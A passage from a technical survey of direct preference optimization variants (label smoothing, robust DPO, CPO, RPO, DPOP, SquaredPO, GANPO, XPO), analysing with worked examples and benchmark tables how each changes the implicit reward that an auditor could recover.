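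Label smoothing adds ε times the winner's lead to the plain DPO loss. The added term pulls the two scores together whichever response won. At the population minimizer, the predicted preference is p − ε(2p − 1), so every preference moves toward an even split. If the labels are in fact correct and ε = 0.1, the target reward differences in the three-response example are 0.55, 0.55 and 1.05. The reward shrinks, and the targets no longer add up, because the first two (each 0.5465 to four places) sum to 1.09, while the target for the direct comparison is 1.05.

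Smoothing also helps with one-sided labels by keeping the best lead finite. If a always beats b, the best lead is log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.20 at ε = 0.1, instead of infinity. The developer sets this lead by choosing ε, so it doesn't measure how much better a is.

### Correcting for flipped labels

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to undo the errors. Suppose annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but each label then flips with a known probability ε below one half. The corrected loss is

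[−(1 − ε) log σ(u_w) + ε log σ(−u_w)] / (1 − 2ε)

and the same identity turns it into

−log σ(u_w) − ε/(1 − 2ε) · u_w

The extra term in robust DPO has the opposite sign from the one in label smoothing, so it pushes the scores apart. Random flips multiply the average lead of the true majority by 1 − 2ε, and the correction exactly reverses this. The expected loss on the flipped labels therefore equals the plain DPO loss on the original ones, and robust DPO recovers the true reward when ε matches the actual flip rate.

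Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, connect the two methods to a third loss, the exact likelihood of a label under a known flip rate:

−log[(1 − ε)σ(u_w) + εσ(−u_w)]

Label smoothing is an upper bound on this loss, because it averages the logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of the average. The exact likelihood has the same population minimizer as robust DPO when ε is right. The table shows the targets in the three-response example after 10% of the labels flip at random:

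| Loss | a over b | a over c | a over b plus b over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Robust DPO or exact likelihood, ε = 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Robust DPO or exact likelihood, ε = 0.2 | 0.96 | 2.20 | 1.91 |

Smoothing makes the shrinkage worse because it adds simulated label flips to the real ones. Overestimating the flip rate exaggerates the reward instead, and again makes the targets non-additive. If the observed preference for some response exceeds 1 − ε, neither of the corrected losses has a finite minimizer.

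Robust DPO is also risky for datasets with one label per pair, because its loss has no lower limit. As the winner's lead grows, the first part of the loss levels off, but the second part, −ε/(1 − 2ε) · u_w, keeps falling linearly. The exact-likelihood loss also keeps falling as the lead grows, but it levels off.

All these methods treat every label alike, but Luo and colleagues give each comparison its own reliability weight. The weight ranges from 1 for a trusted label to 0 for a reversed one, with 1/2 for an uninformative label. A penalty keeps most weights at 1, and training lowers the weight of a label that strongly conflicts with the model's predictions. In their experiments with 10–30% flipped labels, the win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels grew, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on clean labels.

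The method's own theory shows a limit on using it to read a reward. Even someone who knew the true rewards couldn't reliably tell from one label whether it had been flipped. When flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true reward difference. That is one time in three for a–b and one time in five for a–c. Most people who chose c over a in the example made no mistake, since under the Bradley-Terry model one choice in five should go that way. If training reverses those labels, a wins every comparison and the fitted difference has no finite value. The consistency theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that reward differences grow with the size of the dataset, and it covers only the direction of the fitted parameters, while an auditor also needs their size. The method also beat DPO on clean labels,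 which suggests that it gains from something other than repairing errors.

### Does the equivalence require a good reference?

Yang and colleagues motivate a different margin with a claim about plain DPO. They say that DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. This requires

log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β

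When the reference favors the worse response too strongly, they argue, RLHF accepts a policy that still favors it, while DPO pursues something else.

We can test the claim on one pair. Let the reference log ratio be −3 and the reward difference divided by β be 1, which violates the condition. The RLHF optimum has a log ratio of −3 + 1 = −2. The DPO minimizer has to match the true preference probability, so its implicit reward difference must equal the true one, and its log ratio is also −2. Minimizing the DPO loss therefore doesn't push the log ratio past the RLHF optimum. With β = 1, people prefer the better response 73% of the time, and the average DPO loss is 0.58 at this policy, compared with 0.86 for a policy that gives both responses equal probability.

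The proof reaches the opposite conclusion because it omits the labels in which the other response wins. It raises the winner's log ratio slightly above the RLHF optimum and shows that −log σ of the winner's lead falls. This happens for every pair, including those that satisfy the condition, so by the same argument DPO and RLHF would never agree. The argument applies to one-sided labels, for which DPO does increase the winner's lead without bound, whatever the quality of the reference. With Bradley-Terry labels in both directions, the two optima agree for any reference that gives every response a positive probability.

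Yang and colleagues identify a real disagreement between the optimal policy and the labels. Both DPO and RLHF can produce a model that is more likely to write the worse response. For Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that the condition fails for 45.5% of preference pairs. The reference log ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the average correction from the reward was only 0.20. Log ratios this large are unsurprising for whole responses, because a longer response usually has a much lower probability just from containing more tokens. The sign of the log ratio therefore often reflects length more than the model's preference. A developer may still want the policy to favor every chosen response, but that is an additional requirement that DPO was never guaranteed to meet.

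### A preference term in the RLHF objective

To meet the new requirement, Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective:

maximize E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ E_data[log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)]

They call the method constrained preference optimization (CPO). This is a policy-stage term, so the derivative gives the implicit reward directly:

r̂(y) = r(y) + c(y)/π(y) + constant

Here c(y) is γ times the difference between how often y wins and how often it loses in the data. The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation has no closed-form solution.

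A more serious problem is that the objective has no maximum. Log probability has no lower limit, so the policy can make the added term arbitrarily large by moving the probability of a response that often loses toward zero, while the reward and the KL penalty stay finite. The equation for r̂ can therefore describe only a local optimum near the reference. In the three-response example, such an optimum exists only for γ up to about 0.18.

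To get a usable loss, Yang and colleagues replace 1/π with 1/π_ref and subtract this margin from the winner's lead:

γ · [1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)]

The margin no longer changes during training, but the derivation also simplifies c(y), setting it to γ for the winner and −γ for the loser of each pair. In the objective, c(y) is one number for each response, based on all of its wins and losses. Keeping that number would have given the separable offset c(y)/π_ref(y), and the policy would have been the KL-regularized optimum of r + c/π_ref. In the simplified version, the sign of a response's offset depends on whether it is labeled the winner or the loser in that pair.

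With a uniform reference over three responses, each 1/π_ref is 3, so the margin is 6γ for every pair. At γ = 1/6, CPO is exactly the constant-margin loss of the counterexample:

| Version at γ = 1/6 | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | a over b | b over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimum of the stated objective | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 1.44 |
| Separable offset c(y)/π_ref(y) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
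| CPO loss | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

An auditor who knows the pair frequencies can recover r from either of the first two rows. The CPO policy doesn't correspond to the objective the method was derived from.

The same paper proposes E-CPOC, a variant with a hard constraint that the winner's log probability exceed the loser's by at least γ. Its margin is β times the amount by which the reference falls short of this lead, slightly smoothed. Yang and colleagues state that the trained policy always achieves the required lead under the Bradley-Terry model. But the margin again depends on which response won. With β = 1, a required lead of 1, a reference log ratio of −3 and a 55% preference for the first response, the margin without smoothing is 4 when the first response wins and 0 when the second wins. The minimizer's log ratio is then −0.21, so the policy still gives the less preferred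 response a higher probability. The guarantee would hold if the margin stayed with the first response in both cases. Yang and colleagues did not test E-CPOC experimentally.

### The margin for long responses

The CPO margin also becomes extremely large for long responses. In the example, 1/π_ref is 3. A 300-token response with a typical probability of one half per token has a probability of about 10^(−90), so at γ = 0.25, the value in the main experiments, the margin would exceed 10^89. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a number that large. Even if it could, the weight on every pair would be almost exactly 1, and training would raise each winner's probability and lower each loser's without weighting the pairs differently. This is the unweighted baseline that collapsed into repetition when Rafailov and colleagues tried it.

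The published algorithm uses the formula unchanged. The paper also suggests a constant margin, but sets it to the average of the same inverse probabilities, which would be just as large. In its analysis of CPO as a ranking loss, the total margin is 2γ, which is correct only if the reference gives both responses a probability of 1. The reported runs must have used either probabilities on some other scale or a margin of ordinary size. An auditor would need to know which of these was used before trying to correct the implicit reward.

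The bound on the error from replacing 1/π with 1/π_ref doesn't help here. It holds only if γ is at most β/(2e) times the lowest reference probability, reduced further to account for the size of the rewards. At β = 0.1, γ would have to be below 0.02 even if that probability were 1.

### What CPO achieved

These problems concern the derivation, and a method with a faulty derivation can still train good models. Yang and colleagues compared CPO with nine other methods and the untrained starting point on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Some of the results are:

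| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.2% | 13.5% | 19.2% (17.8–20.7) |
| IPO | 21.5% | 20.4% | 26.9% (25.3–28.5) |
| Length-penalized DPO | 24.3% | 25.0% | 28.5% (26.6–30.0) |
| DPO | 24.6% | 25.1% | 28.9% (27.2–30.4) |
| SimPO | 23.5% | 25.9% | 30.0% (27.3–32.3) |
| CPO | 25.2% | 26.6% | 32.6% (30.7–35.0) |

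CPO came first on all three measures. Its lead over DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, looks real because their intervals don't overlap, but SimPO's interval does overlap with CPO's. The AlpacaEval leads are small. In a separate sweep with a newer judge, the length-controlled win rate fell from 34.0% at γ = 0.25 to 30.9% at 0.35, then rose to 32.9% at 0.40, so neighboring settings differed by more than CPO's lead over DPO.

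A second experiment damaged the reference by training it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 15–17%, and CPO reached 24–28%. This is the best evidence for CPO. It also fits the view that CPO departs from the RLHF optimum instead of restoring it, because exact RLHF with the same KL penalty would, like DPO, have stayed close to the damaged reference.

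Yang and colleagues also tried a more direct remedy, replacing every negative reference log ratio with zero before applying the DPO loss. This removes the negative targets that they blame for DPO's failures. The resulting model's length-controlled win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. If negative targets were the main problem, the gap should have been much smaller. CPO's advantage probably comes from the extra push that a margin gives to every pair, and that push also distorts the implicit reward.

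## Supervised losses and other penalties outside the comparison

Margins keep preferred responses likely by pushing harder on every pair. Practitioners more often leave the comparison alone and add an ordinary supervised loss on the winner, the same negative log-likelihood that language models minimize in most of their other training:

L(π) = L_DPO(π) − w · E[log π(y_w)]

The weight w is positive. Lambert says the term is meant to keep the preferred text likely in absolute terms, since the DPO loss only makes it more likely relative to the rejected text. Like the squared-probability penalty, the term acts at the reward stage, but unlike that penalty, it comes with a derivation of the reward it produces.

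### From a pessimistic reward to a supervised loss

A reward model fitted to limited data can give a response a high reward simply because no label contradicts it. To guard against this, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, choose the policy that does best against an unfavorable reward:

max over π, min over r:  η · ( E_π[r(y)] − E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L_RM(r)

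Here L_RM is the reward-model loss on the labels, and q is a distribution of responses that the policy should imitate. For each candidate policy, the inner minimization finds a reward function that fits the labels but gives the policy as little reward as possible. A larger η lets the reward function depart further from the labels. The objective includes the average reward under q as a baseline because the labels determine only differences in reward.

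The derivation then takes three steps. First, swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the reward comes first and the policy responds to it. Second, solve the policy's problem for a fixed r. This is the ordinary KL-regularized problem, whose best value is β log Z, and it leaves

min over r:  η · ( β log Z − E_q[r(y)] ) + L_RM(r)

Third, write the reward in terms of its own optimal policy, r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z. The two copies of β log Z cancel, the reference term is a constant, and the result is

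min over π:  L_DPO(π) − ηβ · E_q[log π(y)]

If q is the distribution of winners in the dataset, this is DPO plus a supervised loss of weight w = ηβ. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). The expression after the second step shows that the added term discourages rewards under which some policy could gain a lot by moving away from the imitated responses, which are the rewards that lead to overoptimization. In the one-comparison case where DPO can drift to an unseen response, adding the supervised loss makes the policy that always gives response a the only minimizer.

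### What the guarantee requires

The swap in the first step requires the set of candidate rewards to be compact and the objective to be "convex-like" over it, meaning that for any mixture of two rewards, the set contains a third that does at least as well as the mixture against every policy. Any convex set of rewards qualifies, including linear models, but the rewards that a neural network can express need not form such a set. The KL penalty makes the policy's best response to each reward unique, and Liu and colleagues use this to prove that the policy from the swapped problem also solves the original one.

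They also assume that the true reward is in the set, that all rewards lie between 0 and R, and that the data cover the policy π with which the trained policy has to compete. To define coverage, take any reward in the set and measure its error in two ways: the average error in the reward difference between π's responses and the imitated ones, and the root-mean-square error on the dataset's pairs. The coverage number C is the largest ratio of the first to the second. With N labeled pairs, the trained policy's true reward then falls short of π's by at most

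[ √6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] / (4√N)

with high probability, where ι grows slowly with the size of the reward set. The data need to cover only the competing policy, so the bound tolerates bad responses that nobody ever compared. It is useful mainly for its rate, because at R = 10 the factor (1 + e^R)² is already about 485 million.

The settings behind the bound matter more for interpreting the implicit reward. Both η and β shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so the supervised weight ηβ shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Four times the data therefore calls for a quarter of the weight. The theorem does not cover training that keeps the weight fixed as the dataset grows. It also concerns how much true reward the policy earns, so even when it applies, it does not guarantee that the implicit reward of a particular response is accurate.

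### A fixed weight in the example

With unlimited data, the minimizer satisfies a simple condition. Let p(y) be the share of comparisons that y wins, and W(y) the share that the policy's implicit reward predicts it will win. Setting the derivative of the RPO loss to zero gives

W(y) + η · π(y) = (1 + η) · p(y)

for every response. At the KL-regularized optimum of the true reward, the predictions are right and W equals p, so the condition reduces to π = p. For a fixed positive weight, the true optimum therefore survives only if the winners are already distributed like it.

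In the three-response example they are not. The winners are a, b and c in shares of 0.489, 0.333 and 0.178, while the optimum is 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. The table gives the minimizers at w = 1 and β = 1, with two variants of the loss on the winners and, in the last row, the same term in the reinforcement learning objective:

| Version | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | Implicit reward of a minus b | Implicit reward of b minus c |
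|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Supervised loss on winners | 0.518 | 0.319 | 0.163 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Same, a–c pair ten times as frequent | 0.705 | 0.120 | 0.174 | 1.77 | −0.37 |
| Same as second row, divided by length | 0.430 | 0.381 | 0.189 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Supervised term at the policy stage | 0.530 | 0.310 | 0.160 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The third row is the most worrying for an auditor. People still prefer b to c two times in three, but b is compared so rarely that it makes up only 8% of the winners, against 19% for c. The supervised loss makes c more likely than b, and the implicit reward ranks them in the wrong order. "Pessimistic" here means pessimistic about responses that seldom appear among the winners, including good ones that the developers rarely tested.

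The effect grows as β falls. At β = 0.1, plain DPO gives response a 99.9% of the probability. An RPO weight of 0.1, which keeps η at 1, lowers that to 62%, with 32% for b and 6% for c. The implicit reward for a is then only 0.06 higher than for b, instead of 0.69. The winners' distribution doesn't depend on β. If both responses in each pair are samples from the reference, no response can be more than twice as common among the winners as it is under the reference. Plain DPO with a small β makes much larger changes than that, and the supervised loss limits them.

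A developer could in principle collect data for which the two targets agree. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that if the winners come from a distribution π_w and the losers separately from π_l, the DPO minimizer is proportional to π_ref · (π_w/π_l)^(1/β). If β = 1 and the losers are distributed like the reference, this equals π_w, so adding the supervised loss would not change the minimizer.

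When labels are one-sided, the term makes some reward differences finite. Suppose a always beats b and c, and b always beats c. Plain DPO drives their probabilities to 1, 0 and 0, while adding the term with w = 1 and β = 1 gives 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The implicit reward of a then exceeds that of b by ln 3. For other weights at β = 1, this gap is ln(2 + 1/w), so it depends on the weight the developer chooses. Response c never wins, so its implicit reward still falls without limit.

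### Pessimism or imitation

A different account of the same term comes from Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*. They begin with imitation learning, where a policy tries to match the behavior of an expert. By treating the expert as optimal for some unknown reward, they turn the matching problem into a search for that reward. For one choice of divergence (total variation), the search minimizes β log Z minus the expert's average reward. This is exactly the penalty in Liu and colleagues' second step, and it turns into the ordinary supervised loss in the same way. (The total variation choice strictly also limits the size of the reward, a restriction that the final loss drops.)

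On this account, training with the supervised loss alone learns the reward β log(p/π_ref), for which the winners' distribution would be optimal. In the example, that reward puts a ahead of b by 0.38 and b ahead of c by 0.63. The margins in the second row of the table lie between these values and the true margins, which are both 0.69. The bias arises because the supervised loss treats every winner as an expert demonstration, although a response can beat a worse one without being what an optimal policy would write.

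Like any policy, the RPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Liu and colleagues give a reason to prefer this biased reward when data are scarce, so RPO belongs with the deliberately biased rewards. An auditor who knows w, β and the pair frequencies can correct the bias in this example by solving the condition above for p. For a language model, the same correction would require knowing how often each possible response wins.

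### The same loss at the policy stage

The developers of InstructGPT used a supervised term too, but they put it in the reinforcement learning objective, where it rewarded the policy for keeping ordinary pretraining text likely. If q is the distribution of that text and γ the weight, the objective is

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E_q[log π(y)]

and the formula for policy-stage terms gives

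r̂(y) = r(y) + γ · q(y)/π(y) + constant

This has no closed-form solution for π, but an auditor who knows q can subtract the extra term and recover r. In the last row of the table, q is the winners' distribution and γ = 1. The ratio q/π is 0.92 for a and 1.08 for b, and correcting for this difference turns the measured gap of 0.54 back into 0.69. The mix of pairs affects the result only if the developer takes q from the preference data. Unlike CPO's objective, this one has a finite maximum, because log probabilities can't rise above zero.

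The InstructGPT term is computed on pretraining documents rather than answers to users' prompts, so it would leave those answers unchanged in a model able to represent any distribution. In practice it affects them because the same parameters produce both kinds of text.

### Experiments on chat models

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about seven billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, following the recipes for the Zephyr chat models. They used the chosen responses as the ones to imitate and set η = 0.005. RPO kept the log probability of the chosen responses well above its level under DPO.

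| Measure | DPO (Mistral) | RPO (Mistral) | DPO (Gemma) | RPO (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate, GPT-4 as judge | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

RPO is ahead in every comparison, but the head-to-head rates were measured on 150 prompts, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points, and the Gemma results on AlpacaEval are nearly tied. If the code used the weight ηβ from the derivation, the supervised loss's pull on each preferred response started at 1% of DPO's, so small gains are unsurprising. In a separate Gemma experiment with a weight of 0.2 and the supervised loss divided by length, RPO reached 49.9% accuracy on GSM8K and DPO reached 45.3%, while the two methods scored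 the same on one of two coding tests. These experiments support using the supervised loss as a training aid, but they can't show whether pessimism or plain imitation explains the gains, because both accounts lead to the same loss.

### Experiments on reasoning

The most striking results come from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They had Llama 2 70B Chat write many solutions to each training problem (30 for GSM8K), then paired solutions whose final answers were correct with solutions whose answers were wrong. They trained on the pairs with DPO plus a supervised loss, and repeated the process with the new model as both the source of solutions and the reference. After a single round, the accuracies were:

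| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised loss on winners alone | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO alone | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO plus supervised loss | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

The combined loss scored higher than either part alone on all three tests. Supervised training followed by DPO did worse, scoring 60.3% on GSM8K and 10.5% on MATH. Further rounds of combined training raised GSM8K accuracy to 81.6%. On GSM8K, the log probability of the winning solutions fell under plain DPO and rose when the supervised loss was added. Supervised training alone also raised the log probability of the wrong solutions, to nearly the level of the correct ones, which probably explains why adding DPO helped.

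The setup happens to suit the supervised loss unusually well. A natural reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.1, the value used for GSM8K, the KL-regularized optimum for that reward multiplies the odds of a correct solution by e^10, or about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem 55.6% of the time, the optimum solves it 99.996% of the time and keeps the reference model's proportions among correct solutions. The winners are correct solutions sampled from the reference model, so their distribution is almost the same as the optimum's. Plain DPO only requires the wrong solutions to disappear and doesn't determine where their probability goes. The supervised loss moves it to the winners, as exact reinforcement learning would.

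The match is imperfect because Pang and colleagues sampled at a temperature other than 1 and, on GSM8K, added human-written solutions to the winners. They also divided the supervised loss by the length of the response, which trains the model to imitate winners in proportion to p(y)/|y| and so favors short ones. The fourth row of the first table shows how large this effect can be when lengths differ by a factor of two. Pang and colleagues caution that the term may be unnecessary when the training responses come from other models, and that they tested only tasks with a checkable answer.

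### How strong the supervised pull is

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking DPO* that the supervised loss can dominate training. DPO weights the gradient of the winner's log-probability by β · σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), which shrinks as the winner's implicit reward rises above the loser's, while the supervised loss weights it by a constant w. At the common settings β = 0.1 and w = 1, they calculate that the supervised weight is at least ten times as large from the start.

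This holds only if the supervised loss sums the log probabilities of all the tokens. If the loss is divided by length, as Pang and colleagues do, its pull on a 200-token response is 1/200, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05. It exceeds DPO's pull once the winner's implicit reward is about 2.9 higher than the loser's. An auditor can therefore learn very little from a weight reported without β and without saying whether the loss is divided by length.

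Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of the UltraFeedback data to see where each loss leads. Under plain DPO, both winners and losers became less likely. With the supervised loss, the probability of the winners approached 100% and the model moved far from its reference. Their own method, bounded DPO (BDPO), replaces the loser's probability in the comparison with a mixture of the policy's probability and the reference's, so that driving a loser to zero yields only a limited benefit. On full training runs, they obtained these scores:

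| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3% | 72.7% | 27.5% |
| DPO plus supervised loss | 26.0% | 73.5% | 26.9% |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5% | 72.5% | 29.0% |
| BDPO | 27.2% | 74.3% | 30.0% |

Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. The supervised loss did not improve results on GSM8K, whereas Pang and colleagues gained eleven points. In this experiment the pairs came from a public dataset instead of the model's own attempts, a case Pang and colleagues were unsure about.

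BDPO also distorts the implicit reward when labels disagree. With two responses, a uniform reference, β = 1 and an equal mixture, a two-to-one preference should give an implicit reward difference of 0.69, but the minimizer gives 0.56. The proofs in *Rethinking DPO* cover only one labeled pair per prompt, so the labels can't disagree.

### Supervised terms in released models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses, with a coefficient of 0.2, to large-scale DPO training. The added loss was meant to preserve the desired formatting and stop the log probability of chosen responses from falling. The developers also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss. When a token occurs in both responses, the loss pushes its probability up in one and down in the other, and including formatting tokens led to repeated text at the end of responses and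 abrupt stops. Excluding tokens changes the score that the loss compares, so an auditor who sums over every token would compute a different score.

Later projects kept the term at larger weights. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes an 8-billion-parameter model for judging other models' answers, tested coefficients of 0.5 and 1 and settled on 1. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses Pang and colleagues' loss to make a model less likely to side with its user, and reports that this loss outperformed plain DPO in that setting.

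These reports justify the supervised loss by stability, formatting and the falling probability of chosen responses. None presents it as a way to obtain a particular reward. The falling probability may matter less than people assume. In the iterative experiments of *AIPO* (2024), a modified DPO loss improved performance while the log probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. *AIPO* still added a supervised loss as a precaution against rapid changes in the model's output.

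### DPO-Positive

A supervised loss pulls on the winner all the time. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes only when the winner has become less likely than it was under the reference. In Cho and colleagues' notation, the loss is

−log σ( r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − λ · max(0, −r̂(y_w)) )

This penalty is added for the same reason, but inside the logistic function, where it acts as a margin that grows as the winner's probability falls. It depends on the preference label, because only the winning response can trigger it.

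The difficulty is that probabilities sum to 1. Any policy other than the reference must make some response less likely, and if people sometimes disagree, that response will win some comparisons. In the three-response example, the correct policy lowers b from 1/3 to 2/7 and c from 1/3 to 1/7. Response b wins half of its comparisons and c also wins some, so DPOP penalizes the correct policy:

| λ | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | Implicit reward of a minus b | Implicit reward of b minus c |
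|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.333 | 0.243 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 3.5 or more | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 1, response b stays exactly at its reference probability, because any decrease would trigger the penalty. From λ = 3.5 upward, the best policy is the reference policy. Shifting a little probability from c to a improves most comparisons, but the penalty on the comparisons that c wins outweighs the improvement. An auditor would then find an implicit reward of zero for every response, although the labels contain clear preferences. No correction could recover the rewards, because many different sets of preferences would have produced the same model.

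DPOP works better on datasets with one label per pair, where no response both wins and loses and the policy can raise every winner's probability at once. Cho and colleagues point out that even there, the loss reaches its minimum whenever the loser's probability goes to zero. In their small test with four responses per prompt, DPOP kept winners from becoming less likely, but it barely raised the probability of one winner and left some unseen responses too likely.

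*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the abbreviation DPOP for a different method, which adds a separate penalty on a response the model generated and a gate that controls when the penalty applies. That penalty is outside the comparison and is unrelated to the formula above.

### Changing the divergence instead

Another way to address falling probabilities is to change the objective from which the loss is derived, which keeps the link to a stated reward. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, whose divergence covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, then at the second objective's optimum every dataset response has at most 1/e (about 37%) of its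 reference probability.

The function behind the KL divergence, f(u) = u log u, is lowest at u = 1/e, where u is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference's. Pipano and colleagues therefore recommend functions whose lowest point is at 1 or above. They choose f(u) = ½(log u)², and the resulting method, SquaredPO, compares β(log u)/u for the two responses.

In the three-response example, SquaredPO gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.57, 0.25 and 0.18. The usual log ratio gives a reward gap of 1.12 between a and c, but the method's own formula gives the correct 1.39, so an auditor can correct for the different divergence. The formula depends on (log u)/u, which rises until u = e and then falls, so a response that has become twice as likely gets the same implicit reward as one that has become four times as likely.

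The explanation of the falling probabilities is less secure than the method. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to f moves its minimum without changing the full divergence or the loss. Plain DPO also follows from f(u) = u log u − u + 1, which has its minimum at u = 1 and therefore passes the proposed test. The same loss can't be both prone and resistant to the problem, so the position of the minimum can't determine which it is. Pipano and colleagues still report less displacement than with DPO after training Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries, along with competitive benchmark results.

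### A penalty on hidden states

All the terms so far depend on the probabilities the policy gives to texts. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead penalize changes inside the network. They argue that token probabilities are a poor guide to meaning, since "Hi there" is one letter away from "Hit there" but much closer in meaning to "Good morning to you".

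GANPO runs the dataset's responses through both the policy and the reference and collects the final layer's hidden states, the vectors from which each model computes its next-token probabilities. It adds a penalty to the DPO loss for the difference between the two sets of vectors. Because nobody can write down the probability density of these vectors, GANPO trains two discriminators, small networks that learn to distinguish the policy's hidden states from the reference's. One works on chosen responses and the other on rejected ones. At the same time, GANPO trains the policy to make its hidden states harder to distinguish from the reference's.

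The gains on AlpacaEval 2 were modest but consistent. The length-controlled win rate of Gemma 2 2B rose from 27.8% with DPO to 29.7%, and that of Llama 3 8B from 32.3% to 33.9%. Adding the penalty to SimPO produced similar gains. On four other benchmarks, the Gemma model's scores stayed within half a point of DPO's. The advantage on AlpacaEval prompts grew at high sampling temperatures.

GANPO's penalty on hidden states comes with no reward, and the usual analysis can't derive one because its formulas for reward-stage and policy-stage terms assume that a penalty is a function of the policy. The policy doesn't determine the hidden states. Two networks can give every text the same probability while their hidden states differ, for instance if one network rotates the vectors and its output layer rotates them back. GANPO could penalize only one of these networks, even though both have the same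 implicit reward.

The penalty compares whole collections of vectors, and a network could exchange vectors between contexts, so the penalty could also be zero for a policy that differs from the reference. The architecture determines whether some network can represent the KL-regularized optimum of the true reward without changing the collection, and therefore whether that optimum survives. GANPO therefore falls under the last of the five outcomes, a policy with no stated link to the reward behind the labels.

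An auditor who used the discriminator's score in place of the implicit reward could be misled. The discriminator learned to recognize hidden states typical of the reference, so its score can be high for text that resembles the reference's output, whether or not people would prefer it. The score did correlate with that of a strong independent reward model on text that the Gemma model wrote at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.52, compared with 0.14 and −0.50 for a reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

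## Exploration bonuses

A supervised loss keeps the policy close to responses that people have approved. Exploration bonuses use almost the same term with the opposite sign. Developers add them when training is online. In each round of online DPO, the current policy writes two responses, people or other models label them, and the labeled pair is added to the dataset before the DPO loss is minimized again. The policy learns only about responses that it happens to write.

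*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that online DPO can stall when the reference model rarely produces the better response. In its example, two responses have rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the reference model gives the better one a probability of only e^(−1/(8β)). Almost every round compares the worse response with itself, so the model learns nothing from it. With a probability of roughly 37%, online DPO can make no progress for the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

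### The added term

Their method, XPO, takes one response per round from the current policy and one from the reference. Averaged over pairs, its loss is

L(π) = L_DPO(π) + α · E_ref[log π(y)]

where the expectation runs over the reference's responses and α > 0 is the weight of the bonus. Because training minimizes the loss, the plus sign means that training makes the reference's usual responses less likely. Their probability has to go elsewhere, and the DPO part of the loss resists where the labels show that the usual responses are good.

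In the two-response example, the model can represent only the reference and the true optimum. Both have the same DPO loss when a response is compared with itself, so online DPO stays at the reference. Any positive α breaks the tie, because the optimum gives the worse response a much lower probability. XPO then switches to the optimum, generates the better response and gets a useful label. If the untried response had been bad, the label would have corrected the mistake.

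Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, derive the same term for their method, SELM, from a biased reward fit:

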